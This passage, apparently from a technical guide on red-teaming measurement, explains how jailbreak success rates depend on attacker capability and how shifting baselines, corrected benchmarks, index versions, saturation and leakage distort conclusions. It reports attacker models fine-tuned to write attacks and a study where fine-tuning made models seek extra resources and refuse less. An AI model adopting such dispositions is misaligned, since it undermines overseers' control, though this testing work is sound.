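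Adapted attacks give a better estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve, but the true figure may be higher because a more skilful attacker might find something the testers missed. Zhang and colleagues say their method does not replace red-teaming. Testers with enough time can use the fixed set to compare models, then run adapted attacks with an equal budget for each model and report those results separately.

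### The attacker's strength

How well an adapted attack works depends on the skill of the person or model that adapts it. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They fine-tuned 22 open models not to refuse to write attacks, then used them against 29 targets. Each attacker had up to 25 tries to persuade or trick a target into fulfilling each of 50 harmful goals, and a separate judge scored every response.

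Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, succeeded more often. Targets with higher scores were generally harder to attack, especially once they outscored the attacker.

Panfilov and colleagues predict success from the capability gap between the two models:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. For each target, they fitted a straight line relating the logit of the ASR to the gap. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve. The median line across targets, leaving out a few early Llama models that it fitted badly, is:

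logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The line gives these predictions for hypothetical pairs:

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | 60% | +0.98 | 71% |

Suppose a developer's new model scores 80% where the old one scored 60%, and its red team keeps using an attacker that scores 60%. The line predicts that ASR will fall from 31% to 8%. The new model is harder for that attacker, but an attacker that also scored 80% would bring the predicted ASR back to 31%. If the old model is still in use, its predicted ASR against the stronger attacker would be 71%, although the model itself had not changed.

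The line is only a rough guide. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than expected from their scores, perhaps because of unusually strict safety training. MMLU-Pro also does not directly measure persuasion. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in social science subjects than with those in science and engineering, which may mean that understanding people helps, but the study did not test this. The newest commercial targets outscored every attacker, so their low ASRs do not show how they would fare against an equally capable attacker.

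The attacker therefore needs its own baseline. Before each campaign, testers can run it against a reference model they have attacked before, with the same goals, number of tries and judge. If the attacker usually succeeds on 60% of the goals and now succeeds on only 20%, something has probably gone wrong with the attacker or the set-up, and a low ASR on the new model would be weak evidence that the model is robust. For example, the attacking model may have started refusing to write attacks. Human red-teamers can run the same check by spending a session on an older model, although they may remember what worked last time.

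Testers should also record the attacker's version, its score on a capability test and any model that gives it feedback. When Panfilov and colleagues replaced the feedback model with a stronger one, the attacker's top-ranked prompt succeeded more often, but the attack success rate over all 25 tries barely changed. A success rate based only on the top-ranked prompt therefore depends partly on the feedback model.

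## How reference points shift between model versions

A baseline can go out of date within months, but red teams are tempted to reuse one for that long because full elicitation is expensive. The company that hosts the model may alter it, the makers of a benchmark may correct their tasks, and newer models may become too capable for the suite to measure. Any of these can change a score as much as an attack does.

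### The hosted model changes

Outsiders usually access a commercial model by name through a company's servers, and they can't see what runs there. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

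Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), replied that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the study showed a loss of capability. They reasoned that a model gets its capabilities from a first, very expensive stage of training that the developer never repeats, while cheap and frequent fine-tuning changes how it behaves. (This argument is weaker today, because developers now also use later training to add abilities.)

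Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised the test. In the study's first version, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime". They tried 500 composite numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that the model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March model called almost every number prime and the June model called almost every number composite, but neither was really checking for divisors. On the all-prime test, this change of guess looked like a collapse in accuracy. GPT-3.5 changed its guess in the opposite direction, which would look like a great improvement on the same test.

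The 84% and 51% figures come from a later version of the study, which added composite numbers. A model that always answers "composite" gets half of a balanced set right, so 51% fits the description of the June model. But always answering "prime" would also score 50%, so that strategy doesn't explain the March model's 84%. The March model may have recognised easy composites, such as even numbers, which Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded. The June model tended to answer without showing its reasoning, even when the prompt told it to think step by step. So its performance with that prompt may really have fallen, but a different prompt might have restored it.

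The programming result has a simpler explanation. The June model had started adding text around its code, and the study checked only whether the whole output would run, not whether the code was correct.

A red team could easily mistake such a change for the effect of a jailbreak. Suppose it measured its baseline on the prime-number test in March, at 84%, and in June tried a jailbreak that had no effect on the model's ability. The model would score 51%, and the apparent jailbreak tax would be (84 − 51) ÷ 84, or 39%. That is more than the average loss Zhu and colleagues measured for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in their study.

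Chen, Zaharia and Zou could tell the two versions apart because OpenAI offered dated snapshots. Red-teamers should use snapshots where they exist, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI maintained them for only a few months. The service behind a fixed name can still change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 post-mortem in which Anthropic described three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to its programming interface. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another fault put stray characters into the output.

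To see how much this could matter, suppose a model normally scores 80% and misrouted requests score only 40%. If 16% of requests go astray, the average becomes:

0.84 × 80% + 0.16 × 40% = 73.6%

The fault has removed 8% of the baseline, about as much as the average jailbreak took from Opus 4.6 at maximum effort.

Chishti and colleagues may have seen another unannounced change. They ran 25 programming prompts three to five times each on several Claude models through the website. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, while Sonnet 4.5 stayed stable. They suggest that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure. The evidence is weak because it concerns one function and the models gave varying results even when nothing had changed. As they acknowledge, an outsider can't tell whether a difference comes from new weights, a new safety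 policy, the serving system or chance. The strongest evidence of silent changes comes from providers that admit to them, so it is hard to know how many others there are.

### Corrected tasks and answer keys

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems, most of them private, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

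| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports, based on Epoch's posts, that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. If all 19 errors in Tier 4 caused graders to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 31 out of 50 (62%) on the old version and 100% on the new one. Real models will have gained less, because they can't solve every problem and some errors may not have affected the answer.

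A red team that compares scores across the two versions can miss a real drop in performance. Suppose a model scored 50% on the old problems without an attack and would score 60% on the corrected ones. If a jailbreak lowers its score on the corrected set to 50%, the attack seems to have no effect compared with the old baseline, though it has cut the model's score by a sixth.

Other flawed benchmarks stay in use without a correction. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model has to fix a fault, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI selected these tasks in 2024 after experts had screened out many bad ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious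 flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a function named exactly `get_annotation`. Others checked for features that the description had left out.

OpenAI's audit found 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the whole set. A model without inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score above 84%, and the limit may be lower, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. The best published score had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Someone who didn't know about the flaws might have concluded that progress in programming was slowing, when the models were running out of tasks that they could fairly be expected to pass.

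Such flaws do less harm when testers use the same tasks with and without the attack. Suppose a model solves 80% of the 418 other tasks normally and 60% under a jailbreak, but none of the 82 flawed ones in either case. Its scores on all 500 tasks are 66.9% and 50.2%. Including the flawed tasks reduces the drop from 20 points to 16.7, but the relative drop is still 25%.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI still lists the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks and significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. Two reports can therefore use the same benchmark name for scores from different sets of tasks and different software. Changing the harness alone can shift a score by 36 points, as the two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

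### A new scale for the same models

Many reports describe a model's general ability with a single index, and the index's publisher may change the formula. For example, the company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, it scored 51 on version 4.3, which has harder tests.

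The new versions also changed the score gaps between models. On version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September, GPT-6 Astra was four points ahead of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.3, days later, it was six points ahead, scoring 53 to Sol's 47. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points therefore can't convert both models' scores from one version to the other.

Replacing one programming test shows how reference points shift. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis reports 59.1% for Astra and 39.9% for Sol. The test counts for 10% of the index, so it contributes 1.9 of the six points between them. The four-point and six-point leads are both accurate, since each describes performance on a particular mixture of tasks. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses a different scale, also puts Astra ahead, at 166 to Sol's 162, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads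 on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Astra scores 57 on the current version 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored five points higher on the same version, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts it at about 62. Comparing that with the 53 from September would give a gain of nine points instead of five.

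Comparing scores from different versions can also lead a red team to misexplain attack results. Suppose attacks succeed more often against a new model that scores 55 on version 4.3 than against an old one that scores 61 on version 4.1.1. A red team that overlooks the version change might argue that the new model is less capable, so the extra successes must come from greater willingness. That argument fails because the new model is probably the more capable of the two.

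Some changes affect only the grading. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records two cases in which the company replaced a grading model because its provider had deprecated it. Red teams that use a hosted model as a judge face the same problem, even if they record its version. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis changed the graders for three tests and updated the grading of a fourth, and it attributed a slight rise in scores to the more robust grading. In September it raised the time limit on another test from 60 to 300 seconds because correct but slow programs had failed under the old limit.

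Artificial Analysis says in its announcement of version 4.2 that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through major launches, but that the frontier was moving too fast to wait any longer. It then issued four versions in September alone. Readers can treat the version number as part of the score, as Sebastian Raschka does in his online gallery of language models. The gallery keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and leaves the new field empty for a model that has only an old score. Putting old and new scores on one scale takes further work with tasks or models common to both versions.

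### Suites that models outgrow

An unchanged suite can stop separating stronger models from weaker ones, because once most models score close to the maximum, a better model has almost no room to score higher. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its index in version 4.2 for this reason. When the company made its whole index harder in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to VentureBeat.

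A reference suite can saturate quickly, so one that suits this year's models may be too easy for next year's. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and later reported that the best models' scores on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark for flaws too.

In red-teaming, a saturated baseline can make a gain in ability look like a change in willingness. Suppose an old and a new model both score 97% on an easy reference suite. Each attempts half of the long harmful tasks it receives, but the old model can finish 30% of tasks that long and the new one 60%.

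| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference suite | 97% | 97% |
| True attempt rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful tasks finished, if attempted | 30% | 60% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 15% | 30% |
| Attempt rate estimated from the suite | 15% | 31% |

The new model is just better at long tasks, which the suite no longer measures. The estimate in the last row divides the ASR by the suite score, so it makes it look as if the new model attempts twice as many harmful tasks. Its developer might then spend months on refusal training to find out what went wrong.

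### Suites that leak

Leakage causes the opposite error, because memorised answers raise the baseline. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time against both versions of a model, but leaked answers raise the newer version's score on the benign tasks from 50% to 80%. The estimated attempt rate falls from 20 ÷ 50 = 40% to 20 ÷ 80 = 25%, so the newer version appears to resist more attacks even though its behaviour under attack hasn't changed.

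The audit of SWE-bench Verified gives unusually direct evidence of leakage. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the possibility that a later release of the software had added it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each, varying its approach. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce an original fix or exact details of a task description in some cases. Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The exercise shows that all three models had seen some of the material,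 but not how many points each had gained from it, and OpenAI published no corrected scores.

Private tasks reduce the risk. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% in version 4.2, and raised it to 45% in version 4.3. But one developer may still have access to a private task. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on them, but anyone using those problems to compare its models with a rival's has to trust that it didn't.

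Replacing a reference suite fixes saturation or leakage, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Testers can reduce this problem by running both suites on the same models before they retire the old one.

### The comparator moves

The reference can also be another model, usually the previous release. Suppose a developer reviews a new model only if it scores more than two points above its predecessor on a test of dangerous capability. Ten releases that each gain two points add 20 points in total, and none triggers a review.

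Small gains added up across GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors on the Intelligence Index, although the index measures general ability and no developer is known to use it as a trigger like this. Based on the gains in Artificial Analysis' article on GPT-6.1 Sol (2026), GPT-6 Sol scored one point above GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored four points above GPT-6 Sol. A rule that allowed gains of up to four points would have passed each release when compared with the one before it, but not the five-point gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol. The next release, GPT-6.2 Sol, gained another two points, but this was on version 5 of the index, which had a different scale, so those points can't simply be added to the earlier five.

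Most suites also have too few questions to enforce a two-point limit. By Miller's sample-size formula, if the two models differ on 20% of answers, testers would need about 3,900 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain. With a 200-question suite, a developer could honestly report "no significant difference" for ten versions in a row, even if each scored two points higher than the last.

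Developers judge risk against models that people can already use. Anthropic, for example, concluded that Fable 5.1 adds nothing on cyber tasks beyond Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

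The argument for comparing a new model with existing ones is that withholding it protects nobody if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. A developer that ignored existing models might put its effort into restrictions that only inconvenience honest users. The comparison is also relatively easy to do well, because testers can run both models on the same tasks with the same judge, which cancels out many errors.

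But this argument holds only if the people in question can actually get the older model, and if its safeguards are no stronger than the new one's. It also does not establish whether the older model was safe. If two developers each cite the other's latest release, both can keep raising the level of risk while truthfully claiming to add little to it. A comparator may also be replaced quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page already marks the model as deprecated in favour of GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later.

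A fixed comparator avoids the gradual rise. The same version of OpenAI's framework sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. But the conditions of a fixed date become harder to reproduce each year. The internet-only group in the trial by Hong and colleagues comes fairly close to the 2021 conditions, but that trial took eight weeks.

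The two kinds of comparison work better together. A developer could require a review if a model scores more than two points above its predecessor or more than five above the last release that had a full review. If each release scored two points higher than the one before, the third would be six points above the last fully reviewed release and would trigger a review. The comparison with the predecessor would still catch a sudden jump.

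| What changed | How it shows in the data | Red-team conclusion it spoils |
|---|---|---|
| The hosted model, under the same name | Unattacked answers differ between dates, in accuracy or format | "The jailbreak reduced the model's ability" |
| Tasks or answer keys | Most models' scores move in the same direction; the number of tasks may differ | "The attack cost the model nothing" |
| The judge or grading rules | The same saved answers get different verdicts | "The new version is easier to attack" |
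| The version of an index | Every model's score shifts, by different amounts | "The new model is less capable, so its higher ASR comes from willingness" |
| Saturation | Old and new models both score near the maximum | "Ability is unchanged, so the model has become more willing" |
| Leakage into training data | Scores rise on the old tasks but not on newly written ones | "The new version resists more attacks" |
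| The comparison model | Each step is small, but the gain over a fixed older model is large | "The new model adds no significant risk" |

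## Detecting shifts and linking old scores to new

A red team can catch most of these changes by rerunning its frozen suite without any attack and comparing the results with earlier ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the suite several times on the unchanged system to learn how much the score varies by chance.
2. Set an alarm limit, meaning a distance from the usual score beyond which the team will investigate.
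3. Rerun the suite on a schedule, and after every known change to the model, harness, judge or tasks.
4. When a score crosses the limit, look for the cause by altering one component at a time.
5. Before retiring a suite, run it alongside its replacement to find out how scores on the two correspond.

An assistant's behavior can shift without any change to its software. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that an assistant that looks things up in a company's documents may behave differently after someone updates them.

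### Normal variation and the alarm limit

The usual confidence interval for a benchmark score is too wide for an alarm limit, because it allows for the luck of which questions the makers chose. A frozen suite has the same questions every time, so only the variation between runs matters. Suppose a model always solves 152 of 200 tasks, never solves 32, and solves each of the other 16 half the time. Its average score is 80%, and the standard deviation (SD) of a single run is:

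√(16 × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 200 = 1 percentage point

The formula that allows for the choice of questions gives 2.8 points, and a team that used it would miss many real changes.

Testers estimate the SD from repeated runs, which they should spread over several days because the same model can give different results on different servers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports differences of up to about three points between server instances.

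A limit of 1.96 SDs either side of the average gives a false alarm in 5% of checks. That sounds acceptable, but a team that checks every week makes 52 checks a year. If the checks are independent:

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

A team that gets several false alarms a year will soon stop investigating them. Widening the limit to three SDs reduces the annual chance of a false alarm to 13% but makes real changes harder to detect. A better rule is to keep the narrow limit, rerun the suite at once whenever a score crosses it, and raise the alarm only if the second score falls outside the limit on the same side. The table compares the three rules for a model whose scores have an SD of one point.

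| Alarm rule | At least one false alarm in a year | Real three-point drop caught at the first check |
|---|---|---|
| One run outside 1.96 SDs | 93% | 85% |
| One run outside 3 SDs | 13% | 50% |
| Two runs outside 1.96 SDs, on the same side | 6% | 72% |

The last rule gives fewer false alarms than the three-SD limit and catches more real drops, but it requires about three extra runs a year. It has only a 27% chance of catching a two-point drop at any one check, but over a 90% chance of catching it within eight weeks if the drop persists.

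These figures assume that the team knows the true average and SD. If it estimates both from ten runs, a three-SD limit gives a false alarm in about 2% of checks instead of 0.3%. With thirty runs, the rate falls to about 0.6%. Monitoring more scores also adds false alarms: with five independent suites and the three-SD limit, the annual chance of a false alarm rises from 13% to 50%.

### Tasks that change in opposite directions

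An average can stay the same while many individual results change. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They covered five ordinary updates and one much larger jump. The models always output the most probable next word, so random sampling could not cause the changes in results.

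When Llama 3 8B gave way to Llama 3.1 8B, the score on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions fell by just 0.6 points. The published figures imply roughly these counts:

| | Llama 3.1 right | Llama 3.1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 right | 674 | 277 |
| Llama 3 wrong | 259 | 1,790 |

The new version got 277 questions wrong that the old one had got right, but it also corrected almost as many of the old one's errors. The average score therefore hardly changed, even though about 18% of the individual results did.

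Many of these may have been lucky guesses, since both versions got only about a third of the questions right. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 solved about 90% of the problems, and Qwen3 failed only 2.6% of those. At the other extreme, Mistral 0.3 failed 55% of the MATH problems that version 0.2 had solved, even though its overall score was 1.8 points higher.

A suite's average score can stay the same while success on individual task types changes, which can mislead testers who use benign twins to interpret failed attacks. Suppose an update lowers an agent's success on email tasks from 80% to 40% and raises its success on browser tasks from 40% to 80%. If the suite has equal numbers of each, the average stays at 60%. When the agent then fails to forward a private email, a tester who relies on the old twin results may mistake its reduced ability to use email for resistance.

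The remedy is to count the tasks that change in each direction and compare the total with the number that change anyway between two runs of the same version. *A Calibrated Instrument* notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in their 2023 comparison of GPT versions, found that an unchanged version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. Testers should also choose a few groups of tasks in advance, such as email and browsing, and set a separate limit for each, because testing all 200 tasks separately at the 5% level would produce about ten false alarms every time.

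Sheng and Lu looked for signs that could predict which answers an update would spoil by turning them from right to wrong. On MMLU-Pro, ranking answers by the new model's low confidence placed an answer the update had spoiled above one it had not 82–85% of the time, but only if they already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. Without that knowledge, the figure was 59–63%. On harder mathematics and code, measures of how far the two versions' probabilities differed often worked better, though no measure was best in every case. A red team with an answer key is better off rerunning the whole suite.

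### Shifts in willingness

A capability suite may show no change when a model becomes more willing to do harm, so the scheduled checks should include a few questions about willingness. In *A Calibrated Instrument* (October 2026), Jerry Kaplan tests how small a change such questions can detect. He fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. He then measured whether the models accepted human oversight, refused harmful requests, and turned down chances to gain more resources or influence than a task needed.

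Every version answered the questions twice. The two sets of answers should differ only by chance, so comparing them shows how often the alarm goes off falsely. On the resources test, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of 40 cases, matching the expected 5%.

The resources test had 30 questions, each in six wordings. It had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and settings. More questions would make it more sensitive, but a better judge would help little, because most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers.

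The table shows how much less often Qwen turned down the extra resources than a version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 36 points |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct answers when reasoning was on, but switching off its reasoning revealed a 30-point difference. If a company later shortens the model's reasoning to save money, a willingness check done with full reasoning may no longer apply. Testers should run the questions with reasoning on and off.

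An overall score can also hide these shifts. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the fully harmful training moved the combined score by 2.6 points, which is within the noise, but lowered the score on the resources questions by about 18 points.

Training only on correct medical advice also lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points compared with the original model, although this comparison was not planned in advance. The study covers two small models that Kaplan changed on purpose, so it does not show how often such shifts occur in commercial models.

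### Finding the cause

The easiest check is to run the current judge on saved answers. If its verdicts differ from the original ones, the judge or its rubric is at least part of the cause. Testers can also keep an open-weight model on their own computers as a control. Its weights never change, so if its score moves with the commercial model's, the cause is probably the tasks, harness or judge. If only the commercial model's score moves, testers can run a dated snapshot of that model in the current harness, or the current model in the old harness.

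The effect of one change can depend on another. In January 2026 METR changed both the tasks and the harness with which it measures time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these results for OpenAI's o3:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

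The new harness appears to take 16 minutes off o3's result on the old tasks and add three minutes on the new tasks. The intervals around these figures are wide, but in a separate comparison on the old tasks, o3 also scored higher with the old harness, by a statistically significant margin. When two components change at once, testers should run all four combinations of old and new if they have the resources.

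### Linking through shared models

Once a team has decided to replace a suite, it can link the two scales by running both on the same models. Suppose three models give these scores:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old suite | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| New suite | 42% | 52% | 62% |

Each model scores eight points lower on the new suite, so a later model that scores 66% there would probably have scored about 74% on the old one.

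The conversion adds its own error. If every score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the average shift has a standard error of √(3² + 3²) ÷ √3 ≈ 2.4 points. The 95% interval is ±5.9 points for the new score and ±7.6 points for the converted score.

A constant shift fails near the ceiling. A model that scores 95% on the new suite would convert to an impossible 103%. Even before that point, the conversion is unreliable, because a model that has solved nearly everything on the old suite has no room for eight more points. Applying the shift to logits, which stretch the ends of the scale, avoids the problem:

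logit(old score) = logit(new score) + 0.335

The 0.335 is the average gap between the three models' old and new logits. Adding it converts 66% to 73%, close to the simpler method's result, and 95% to 96%. But the conversion at 95% depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, since no shared model scored above 70%. The shared models should include at least one as strong as those the team expects to test.

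The method also assumes that other models would show the same shift as the three shared ones. If the later model had trained on leaked tasks from the old suite, it would have scored higher on that suite than the conversion predicts.

### Linking through anchor tasks

Testers can't use shared models to link old scores to new ones if the old models are no longer available, which was one reason METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models. Testers can prepare for this by carrying some old tasks into the new suite unchanged, as anchors.

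Suppose an old model scored 60% on the old suite, including 55% on the tasks that later became anchors. Its successor scores 52% on the new suite and 65% on the anchors. The successor is ten points better on identical tasks, even though its overall score is eight points lower. If the anchors represent the old suite well, the successor would have scored about 70% on the old suite.

A small set of anchors can't measure a shift precisely. With 40 anchors, a ten-point gain might mean that eight answers went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, which gives a 95% interval of about ±17 points. Narrowing it to ±5 would take roughly 450 anchors if answers changed at the same rate, or fewer if testers ran each one several times.

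Anchors should cover the range of difficulty and the main kinds of task, and their files, limits and scoring should stay the same. If a new model gains 40 points on five anchors and almost nothing on the rest, those five may have leaked or stopped working properly. Testers should investigate them before using them to link old scores to new.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The same idea extends to a whole collection of benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a model that Ho and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

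expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, which equals the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope, α, measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. For a hypothetical benchmark with D = 140 and α = 0.1, models with capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 would have expected scores of 50%, 73% and 88%.

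A computer estimates all these values together by finding the ones that best fit the published scores. No model needs to have been tested on every benchmark. If one group of models was tested on benchmarks X and Y and a later group on Y and Z, Y connects X to Z. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding ten to every C and every D leaves the predictions unchanged. The size of a unit is also arbitrary.

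The formula assumes that:

- one number is enough to describe a model's capability
- each benchmark keeps the same difficulty and slope for every model and at every date
- scores follow an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%.

Leaked questions, corrected tasks and differences in elicitation all violate the assumption that difficulty stays constant. The curve also fits a four-option test poorly unless it accounts for guessing, and SWE-bench Verified poorly because flawed tasks keep even a perfect model below 100%.

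A single scale doesn't show a model's particular strengths. Two models can have the same index even when one is better at mathematics and the other at operating a computer, so an index cannot replace benign twins.

METR's time horizons rest on a similar curve, but METR takes each task's difficulty from the time a skilled person needs:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human and h is the model's time horizon. METR fits a slope, β, for each AI model, whereas Epoch fits one for each benchmark. METR can therefore describe a difference in reliability between models that Epoch's single number cannot. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes, against 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports that the length of task each could complete 80% of the time was 27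 minutes for Opus and 32 for Codex-Max. That difference is small, though, and METR later found that giving every model the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting separate slopes.

### METR's change of suite

METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised the description or human time of 53 others, which leaves 102 tasks that could serve as unchanged anchors. Some of the remeasured time horizons were:

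| Model | Old suite and harness | New suite and harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (4 h 49 min) | 320 minutes (5 h 20 min) | +11% |

Opus 4.5 had not changed. METR got 270 minutes when it ran the old tasks in the new harness, so the new harness seems to have lowered the figure slightly and the new tasks seem to have raised it. Either change could be due to chance, since the 95% interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old suite and 170 to 729 minutes on the new one.

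The two suites are not interchangeable, even though both use minutes as the unit. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Many of the human times are also estimates, and only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have a measured human time.

The results also show that extending a link beyond the shared models is risky. METR published old and new time horizons for seven models, the strongest of which was Opus 4.5. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the other six models' values predicts a new time horizon of about 530 minutes for Opus 4.5, but METR measured 320. The prediction is within the wide interval around METR's estimate, but it is two thirds higher than the estimate itself.

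In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its time-horizon calculation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the curve fitting had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. This tended to raise the 50% time horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

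The 320-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 predates the correction. If the full 20% applied, it would fall to 256 minutes, below the original 289. But the 289 contained the same mistake, so the drop would not mean that the new suite had lowered the estimate. Testers have to correct both figures before comparing them, which requires saved results for every task.

The choice of curve still matters. METR edited the records of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made its record strictly better, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. A red team that monitored only the time horizon would have mistaken this improvement for a loss of ability.

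### Keeping the old suite, replacing it or running both

Keeping an old suite preserves a long record of scores and requires no new design work. The suite is still good enough for a model whose score falls well within its range, provided the tasks haven't leaked. Replacing it can also change the apparent trend. When METR changed its suite, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

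But consistency does not help once models have outgrown a suite. METR's new suite had more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, which lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in May a notice on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

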